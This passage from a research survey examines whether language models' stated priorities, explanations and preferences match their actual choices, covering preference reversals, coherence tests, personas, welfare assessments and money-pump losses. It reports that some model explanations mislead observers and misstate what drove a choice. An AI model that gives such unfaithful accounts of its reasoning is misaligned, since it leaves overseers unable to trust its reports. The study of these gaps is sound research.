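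The researchers then removed attributes in 314 cases where the one the formula ranked first differed from the one the model named. Removing the formula's top attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the attribute the model named. The formula was therefore a better guide to what drove these choices than the model's own explanation, though the attribute the model named often mattered too.

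### Costs that models can't state and weights that they can

Models seem to do worse when they have to put numbers on their priorities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the four medical tasks described earlier, in which a model diagnoses a patient as ill or healthy, or defers. They used each model's reported probabilities and decisions to estimate how heavily it weighed a missed disease, a false alarm and a deferral. They also asked the model to state these weights, both in general and for particular patients.

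If the penalty for missing a disease is ten times the penalty for a false alarm and deferral is not an option, the model should diagnose illness at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%. If the ratio is three, the cutoff is 25%. A model that states the first ratio but acts on the second will contradict its stated ratio whenever the probability of illness is between 9% and 25%. The table shows how often each set of penalties, combined with the reported probability, gave the decision that the model made.

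| Model | Costs stated in general | Costs stated for the patient | Costs fitted to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The costs that GPT-5 stated at minimal reasoning predicted its decisions worse than picking one of the three options at random. The models often exaggerated how much worse a missed disease was than a false alarm. The comparison favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues estimated them from the model's own decisions, and because some models deferred so often that a near-zero cost of deferral explained almost all their decisions. The costs Llama stated for each patient did about as well as the fitted ones, but neither described its decisions well.

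Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Self-Interpretability* with the random weights they trained into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each of 100 invented characters made its own kind of decision, with a weight on each of five attributes. "Macbeth", for instance, might prefer small flats with low ceilings. The training data included 50 choices by each character but not the weights. The researchers then estimated the learned weights from the models' new choices and, in separate calls, asked the models to report them.

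| Comparison with the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before any training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after extra training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

These are correlations, where 1 would be a perfect match in relative size. Because the weights were random, common sense could not have produced the reports. The extra training also improved reports about new characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Common sense could help with these, because a model's idea of what a character would like could guide both its choices and its reports. Learning the choices might have taught the models the matching descriptions as a side effect, so Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models observed their own workings.

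The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Errors of scale don't affect a correlation, so a model that doubled all its weights when reporting them would still score 1, but a model that doubled a cost ratio would predict the wrong cutoff for diagnosis. Models may be able to report roughly which factors matter more in their choices, but not how much more. Anyone who uses a model's stated priorities to set a budget or a cutoff needs to know how much more.

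### Whether an explanation predicts the next choice

A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the question changes. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed testing this by having a person read a model's explanation and guess the model's answers to altered questions. The guesses should be correct, and the explanation should apply to many questions, not just the original. An uninformative explanation might appear to work if the answers were easy to guess, so newer designs, such as the one in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), have the observer guess once without the explanation and once with it.

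Mayne and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

Suppose a model picks the P-bet and explains that it would take the D-bet only if its expected value were at least twice as high. An observer then predicts the model's choices as the D-bet's prize varies. If the observer's accuracy is 70% without the explanation and 82% with it, the explanation has provided 0.12 / 0.30 = 40% of the possible improvement. The prizes tested should fall on both sides of $80, the point at which, according to its explanation, the model would switch, because if the model takes the P-bet every time, the observer can predict that without the explanation.

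Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, mostly about medical and business records. Other language models tried to predict the tested models' answers. Every model's explanations made these predictions more accurate, by between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the tested models' answers varied between runs.

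Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not intervene when the groups were the same size. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Most of the benefit did not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues substituted explanations from a model in another family (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example) that had given the same answer, and found about 90% as much improvement. The model's own explanations still did consistently better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence of some self-knowledge.

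An explanation can also predict choices and be false. The model in the opening section favoured "Option A", but its stated reason was a dislike of risk. The altered questions should therefore include the changes of order, wording and hint described above, as well as new prizes.

### Choosing a method

In the table, a "pass" is the result that supports the written reasoning. The first five methods come from the previous section.

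| Method | Access needed | What a pass shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short or replace it with filler | Original reasoning, and a way to continue from edited text | The choice depends on having the text | Which statement mattered, or whether it was true |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | As above | The exact wording is not essential | That the text affected the choice at all |
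| Insert an error | As above | The choice can follow a written figure | That the model needed its original figure |
| Resample a sentence | As above, with many continuations | That sentence changes how likely each choice is | That no unwritten motive was at work |
| Probe for the choice before the reasoning | Internal activity | The probe could not find a settled choice in advance | That no better probe could find one |
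| Change the question and look for a mention | Ordinary queries, plus the original reasoning if available | The model disclosed that influence, or the influence had no detectable effect | That the model disclosed influences nobody tested |
| Compare stated and fitted weights | Ordinary queries, with many varied choices | The self-description fits the pattern of choices | What caused any single choice |
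| Predict choices from explanations | Ordinary queries and an observer | The explanation carries information about similar choices | That the stated reason caused the choice |

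## Which answer to treat as the model's preference

Suppose a model picks the P-bet over the D-bet in nine calls out of ten, but prices the D-bet higher just as often. Someone reporting or acting on this result has to decide which ranking is the model's preference, or whether it has one at all. That depends on why choosing and pricing produce different rankings, and researchers hold at least three views about this.

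### One ordering behind noisy answers

On the simplest view, a model has a stable ranking of the options, and each answer is a noisy reading of it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), make the best-known case for this. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a ceramic coffee mug or $5,000, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. Each comparison ran 20 times, half in each order. The researchers then fitted an average utility μ and a noise level σ to every outcome, so that the model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

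Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* is one unit better than *y* and both noise levels are 1, the model picks *x* 76% of the time.

Utilities fitted to some of GPT-4o's comparisons predicted the direction of 92.0% of the others, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Circular preferences were rarer in larger models and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. A probe could also predict the utilities from larger models' internal activity. A model with no preference ordering would be unlikely to produce these results.

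In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made models begin whichever task they picked, so the choices had consequences. Across 20 models, more capable ones produced fewer cycles when choosing which questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). Without the six models that most favoured one position, the correlation weakened to −0.60 and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For workplace tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is true, but if capable models have fewer cycles because they pay less attention to position, their values need not be any more orderly.

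*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that developers increasingly train for coherence directly, for example by rewarding models that admit uncertainty. Such training should make a model's stated confidence more reliable, but it may do little to make its stated preferences more reliable. The earlier finding that a single inferred belief predicts many of a strong model's decisions also concerns beliefs, so it may not extend to preferences.

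The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes almost entirely from one procedure. A model can choose between options without a single cycle and still put the higher price on the bet it rejects. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* found nearly perfect transitivity in twelve models, but how strongly they preferred one asset to another changed when an asset was moved to another position or a plainly worse third asset was added. Many comparisons in the 500-outcome test were also easy, since almost any chooser would take $5,000 over a mug.

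### Small improvements to an option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) made the test harder in *Incoherent Values?* by changing the options slightly. They turned outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into ladders of seven versions, from worst to best. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling happier than ever before. If a model prefers the fourth version to saving an alligator's life, it should also prefer the fifth, which offers more of the same benefit.

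The researchers compared every step of 100 ladders with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, for 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A model passed the test for a ladder and an alternative if it never chose a higher step over the alternative less often than a lower one. The average pass rate was 59.5%. The models evidently understood the ladders, because they picked the better of two steps on the same ladder 97.3% of the time. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, a presentation of the study by the research group MINT, GLM-4.5 Hybrid twice became less likely to choose happiness over the alligator when the amount of happiness offered increased.

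| Model | Never dips, reasoning off | Never dips, reasoning on | Clear trend, reasoning off | Clear trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves coherence and that size does not, since GPT-5.4 mini beat the full model. The last two columns give some reason to doubt the first claim. A model that rejects all seven versions of an option every time also passes, because its acceptance rate never falls. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed little along the ladders. Reasoning reduced the share of clear trends in every row, so some of the apparent gain may come from models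 responding less to the ladder. Scoring only the ladders on which a model's choices change would be more informative.

The test also counts small dips as failures. With 20 independent trials per step, a model whose true choice rate rises from 50% at one step to 60% at the next would still appear to dip about 21% of the time. The study ran at temperature 0, which should remove much of this noise, and most choices were close to unanimous. The failures therefore probably include real inconsistencies, but 59.5% is a poor estimate of how coherent the models are overall.

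### Preferences that depend on the question

Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, John Payne and others instead argued from the experiments on people that we often have no ready-made ranking of unfamiliar options. On their view, people work out an answer when asked, using whatever method suits the question, so a choice and a price can both be sincere and still conflict.

If this view is right, the conflict will have a consistent direction, and collecting more answers won't remove it. The human evidence fits this well, especially the finding that some people gave steady prices that were almost unrelated to their choices. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a study of four models, also found a consistent direction, but it could not establish how often the rankings themselves reversed.

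Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that the surrounding task can have a similar effect. They asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The options were 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money gained and animals saved.

The broad order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But for the average model, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. Exchange rates between outcomes, meaning the ratios of their utilities, were even less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, though part of that difference comes from noise in the estimates.

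Context affected answers more than ordinary noise did in a separate experiment, in which Llama 3.3 70B compared countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least. This seems to contradict the idea that capable models have steadier preferences, but a stronger model may both answer more consistently within one context and pick up more from the context. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. For example, a model writing a Reddit post might choose what a typical Reddit user would say.

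### Preferences that belong to a persona

That possibility leads to the remaining view, that the answers belong to a persona (a character the model adopts) or to a mode of responding. If so, the model as a whole may have no single preference, even if each persona is perfectly consistent.

A mixture of consistent personas can look incoherent. Suppose a model adopts one of three personas at random, and they rank three options, from best to worst, as *x*, *y*, *z*; as *y*, *z*, *x*; and as *z*, *x*, *y*. Two of the three prefer *x* to *y*, two prefer *y* to *z*, and two prefer *z* to *x*. The model's average choices therefore form a cycle, although each persona's ranking is consistent.

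In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such mixtures in seven open models. They first tested a rule that follows from a single ordering with equal noise: if a model usually prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, its preference for *x* over *z* should be at least as strong as each of the other two. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

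That does not rule out a single ordering with unequal noise, which Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows. Suppose a model always prefers $10 to $9, and values a concert ticket at $8 on average, with a standard deviation of $4. It picks $9 over the ticket 60% of the time and $10 over the ticket 69% of the time. The rule requires it to pick $10 over the ticket 100% of the time, so this model breaks the rule despite having one stable ordering.

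A true cycle is stronger evidence. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, gpt-oss-20b picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But the 50 characters form 19,600 triples, so one cycle proves little.

Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many orderings each model used. A mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did, though one ordering was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and subject. The number varied by subject. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering for the car dilemmas but about three for jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five to compare the populations of US cities. Those comparisons have right answers, so the orderings are more likely to be different patterns of error than different sets of values.

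In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which tasks Gemma 3 27B would choose as its usual assistant, then told the model to be evil. The evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15), but the assistant's probe still predicted them to some extent (0.24). When the researchers added the probe's direction to the model's activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other, six personas chose the first task about 95% of the time on average. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 5%. So the personas seem to share some of the internal mechanisms for preferring one task to another, although they prefer different tasks. The researchers found no clear sign of an underlying preference common to all of them.

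The three views make different predictions about a model that chooses the P-bet and prices the D-bet higher:

| View | Effect of more samples | Effect of fixing the persona |
|---|---|---|
| One noisy ordering | The conflict between rankings disappears, if errors are balanced | Little |
| The question shapes the preference | The conflict remains | The conflict remains |
| Several personas or modes | The conflict remains, and prices form clusters | The conflict shrinks or disappears |

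A tester could check the last column by giving the model a detailed persona and asking for the choice and the prices in separate calls. The persona shouldn't mention risk, because a model told that it is cautious might infer which answers to give. The tester would need several personas, in case one suppresses the conflict for some other reason.

The views can also each be right about different things. There is good evidence for a stable broad ordering, while close rankings and exact trade-offs seem to depend much more on the question and context.

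### Letting the model decline to choose

A model may also have no preference between two options, and a forced choice can hide this. *Mind the Gap*, the January 2026 study mentioned earlier, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, then gave them 3,000 dilemmas in which such values conflicted. When the abstract questions allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends", the models gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

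| Where models could decline to choose | Match between stated values and choices | Correlation of that match with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely | −0.20 |
| Abstract questions only | Markedly higher | 0.58 |
| Abstract questions and dilemmas | Around zero or below for many models | −0.04 |

For Llama 3.1 405B, the match rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers. The last column covers 16 models, and only the 0.58 is clearly different from zero. So whether a researcher finds that capable models are better at acting on their stated values can depend on which answers the prompts allow.

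The study left neutral answers out of its rankings. When models could give neutral answers only to the abstract questions, their stated rankings rested on firmer preferences, which should predict choices better. When they could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, some models made so few definite choices that little remained to rank. In those cases, a correlation near zero indicates missing data more than a conflict between stated preferences and choices.

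The two neutral answers, "Depends" and "equal", also mean different things. Whether honesty matters more than privacy depends on the case, so "Depends" is a sensible answer to the abstract question. It is less helpful in a detailed dilemma, where the model already has the facts. A tester should report the two answers separately, and should probably offer only "equal" for bets with stated odds.

*Mind the Gap* also put each model's own stated ranking into the prompt before the dilemmas. This did not reliably make the model's choices match the ranking, and the Claude models' choices matched it less well than before.

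### Task preferences and welfare

These problems also affect research on AI welfare, which studies whether AI systems have interests that matter morally. If they do, a model's preferences might indicate what is good or bad for it. Anthropic's published assessments of Claude include the choices Claude makes between pairs of tasks.

The answer format can change how strong a model's preferences look. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared twelve tasks, such as designing a cheap water filter or a deadly virus, both in free text and in a fixed format that forced a choice. In both formats, the models liked or disliked the same tasks relative to doing nothing, but the strength of the preference often differed a lot, partly because both models frequently refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text. The results support the claim that these models avoid harmful tasks, but not that they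 dislike one task twice as much as another.

Haiku also ranked doing nothing below many single tasks but above doing two of those tasks in a row. This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a person might feel the same way about chores. But it means a welfare assessment can't judge a day's work by adding up ratings for separate tasks.

Wang and colleagues compared models' choices with their free behaviour. They let models write about anything they liked, had another model compose questions that would prompt similar writing, and mixed these with real questions from Quora. Nearly every model liked the composed questions best. This result may reflect writing quality rather than agreement between choices and free behaviour, because the models also preferred well-written questions in general, and a language model's questions may be better written than Quora's.

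In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) compared the values that models expressed and found less agreement between procedures. A model's ratings matched its choices between conflicting values fairly well, but matched what it wrote spontaneously less well. The position of an option affected the choices of all 17 model configurations with usable data. Pairwise choices alone are therefore weak evidence of what a model would do spontaneously.

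### What a reversal can cost

An AI agent could also lose $2 to the money pump that Lichtenstein and Slovic showed their students, if it chose the P-bet over the D-bet but priced the P-bet at $7 and the D-bet at $9.

| Trade | Agent's cash | Agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $9 | Nothing |
| Buys the D-bet for $9 | $0 | D-bet |
| Swaps it for the P-bet | $0 | P-bet |
| Sells the P-bet for $7 | $7 | Nothing |

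If the agent is trading for a user, the user loses the money. The trades work only under certain assumptions:

- The agent will actually trade at the prices it states.
- It will both buy and sell at those prices. Someone who would sell the D-bet for $9 might refuse to pay $9 for it.
- Its choice and prices stay the same after each trade, and it doesn't notice the pattern or keep a record of its losses.
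- Someone offers the trades in this order.

An agent can lose money even if no trader deliberately exploits it. Both bets have an expected value of $8, so the agent loses $1 on average by paying $9 for the D-bet and another $1 by selling the P-bet for $7. A risk-averse user might accept the second loss in return for certainty, but buying the D-bet at $9 adds risk and loses money on average.

Traders can exploit inconsistencies other than reversals. The small model that would pay $7.89 for an object and sell it for $5.17 would lose $2.72 each time it bought and resold the object. An agent can also lose money because its valuations vary randomly. Suppose it values a bet at $6 in half of its calls and at $8 in the other half. A trader can keep offering to sell it the bet for $8 until it accepts, then keep offering to buy the bet back for $6. The agent loses $2 after about four offers on average,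 although its average valuation never changes. So a stable ranking protects an agent only if the agent also limits the effect of random answers, for example by averaging several valuations or remembering what it paid.

### Measuring and repairing the inconsistency

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes measures of such inconsistencies that developers could also use as penalties during training, but reports no experiments. Andrews cites Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who constructed exploitative trades against language models and corrected the models' outputs afterwards.

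For probabilities, the penalty is the largest profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated this for 15 models' forecasts of stock returns. One model gave a 40.00% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise and an 81.67% chance of one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. With bets that pay $1 and are priced at these probabilities, a trader could buy the first two, sell the third, and make about 3.3 cents whatever happened.

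The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar of bets against GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise it tenfold, so a trader might profit just by choosing how to ask. More surprisingly, instructions on how to make the forecast made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent.

Andrews suggests testing a model's preferences by having it spend a budget at different prices. Suppose it spends $6 on three apples when apples cost $2 and bananas cost $1, then spends $6 on three bananas when the prices are swapped. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $3. One measure of this inconsistency is how far the budgets must shrink before the choices stop contradicting each other, which here is by half.

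A model that passes such a test behaves as if it had a consistent goal, but that goal could still be a bad one. A penalty also doesn't show which answer was right, since the agent in the table would stop reversing if it either lowered its price for the D-bet to $6 or started choosing the D-bet. Andrews's three measures cover probabilities, budgets and investments. None compares a choice with a price, though the $2 loss would be a natural penalty for a mismatch between the two. Andrews also recommends giving the model one fixed role during each test, since its answers may differ between roles.

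### Reporting a preference

A tester can report useful results without deciding which of the three views is right.

1. **Ask in the format of the intended use.** If a model will choose sales leads, give it realistic leads and ask it to choose. If it will set bids, ask for bids. Use the same surrounding task and reasoning setting as well. A general questionnaire is a poor substitute, even if it loosely predicts advice.
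2. **Add a second format.** Prices are a good check on choices, and choices on prices. For a welfare assessment, which has no single intended use, include free behaviour too.
3. **Allow indifference.** Let the model answer "equal" in at least some calls, and report how often it does.
4. **Publish the disagreement.** Give the results for each format separately, along with the prompts and any persona. An average of conflicting answers may describe nothing that the model does.
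5. **Claim a ranking only where the formats agree.** This may leave some options unranked.

Here is how the results might look for three sales leads, with 100 calls per question. The choice calls in this example allow "equal".

| Pair | Chooses the first | Chooses the second | Says "equal" | Prices the first higher | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88% | 8% | 4% | 85% | A ranks above B |
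| B and C | 79% | 15% | 6% | 27% | The formats disagree |
| A and C | 21% | 17% | 62% | 54% | No clear preference |

The tester can claim that the model prefers A to B, but can't say where C ranks. Claims about how strong a preference is need more caution than claims about order, so the tester should not say that the model values A twice as much as B until several formats and contexts give similar ratios.

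A company acting on the B and C result should use the answer that matches its decision. If it only needs to know which lead to call first, the choice is more relevant. If the agent will both choose leads and spend money on them, the company should derive both answers from one set of estimates instead of asking for them separately. The model can estimate each lead's payoff and chance of success, and the company can then calculate the ranking and the maximum bid using an attitude to risk it has set. The estimates may still be wrong, but the choice and the bid will be consistent.
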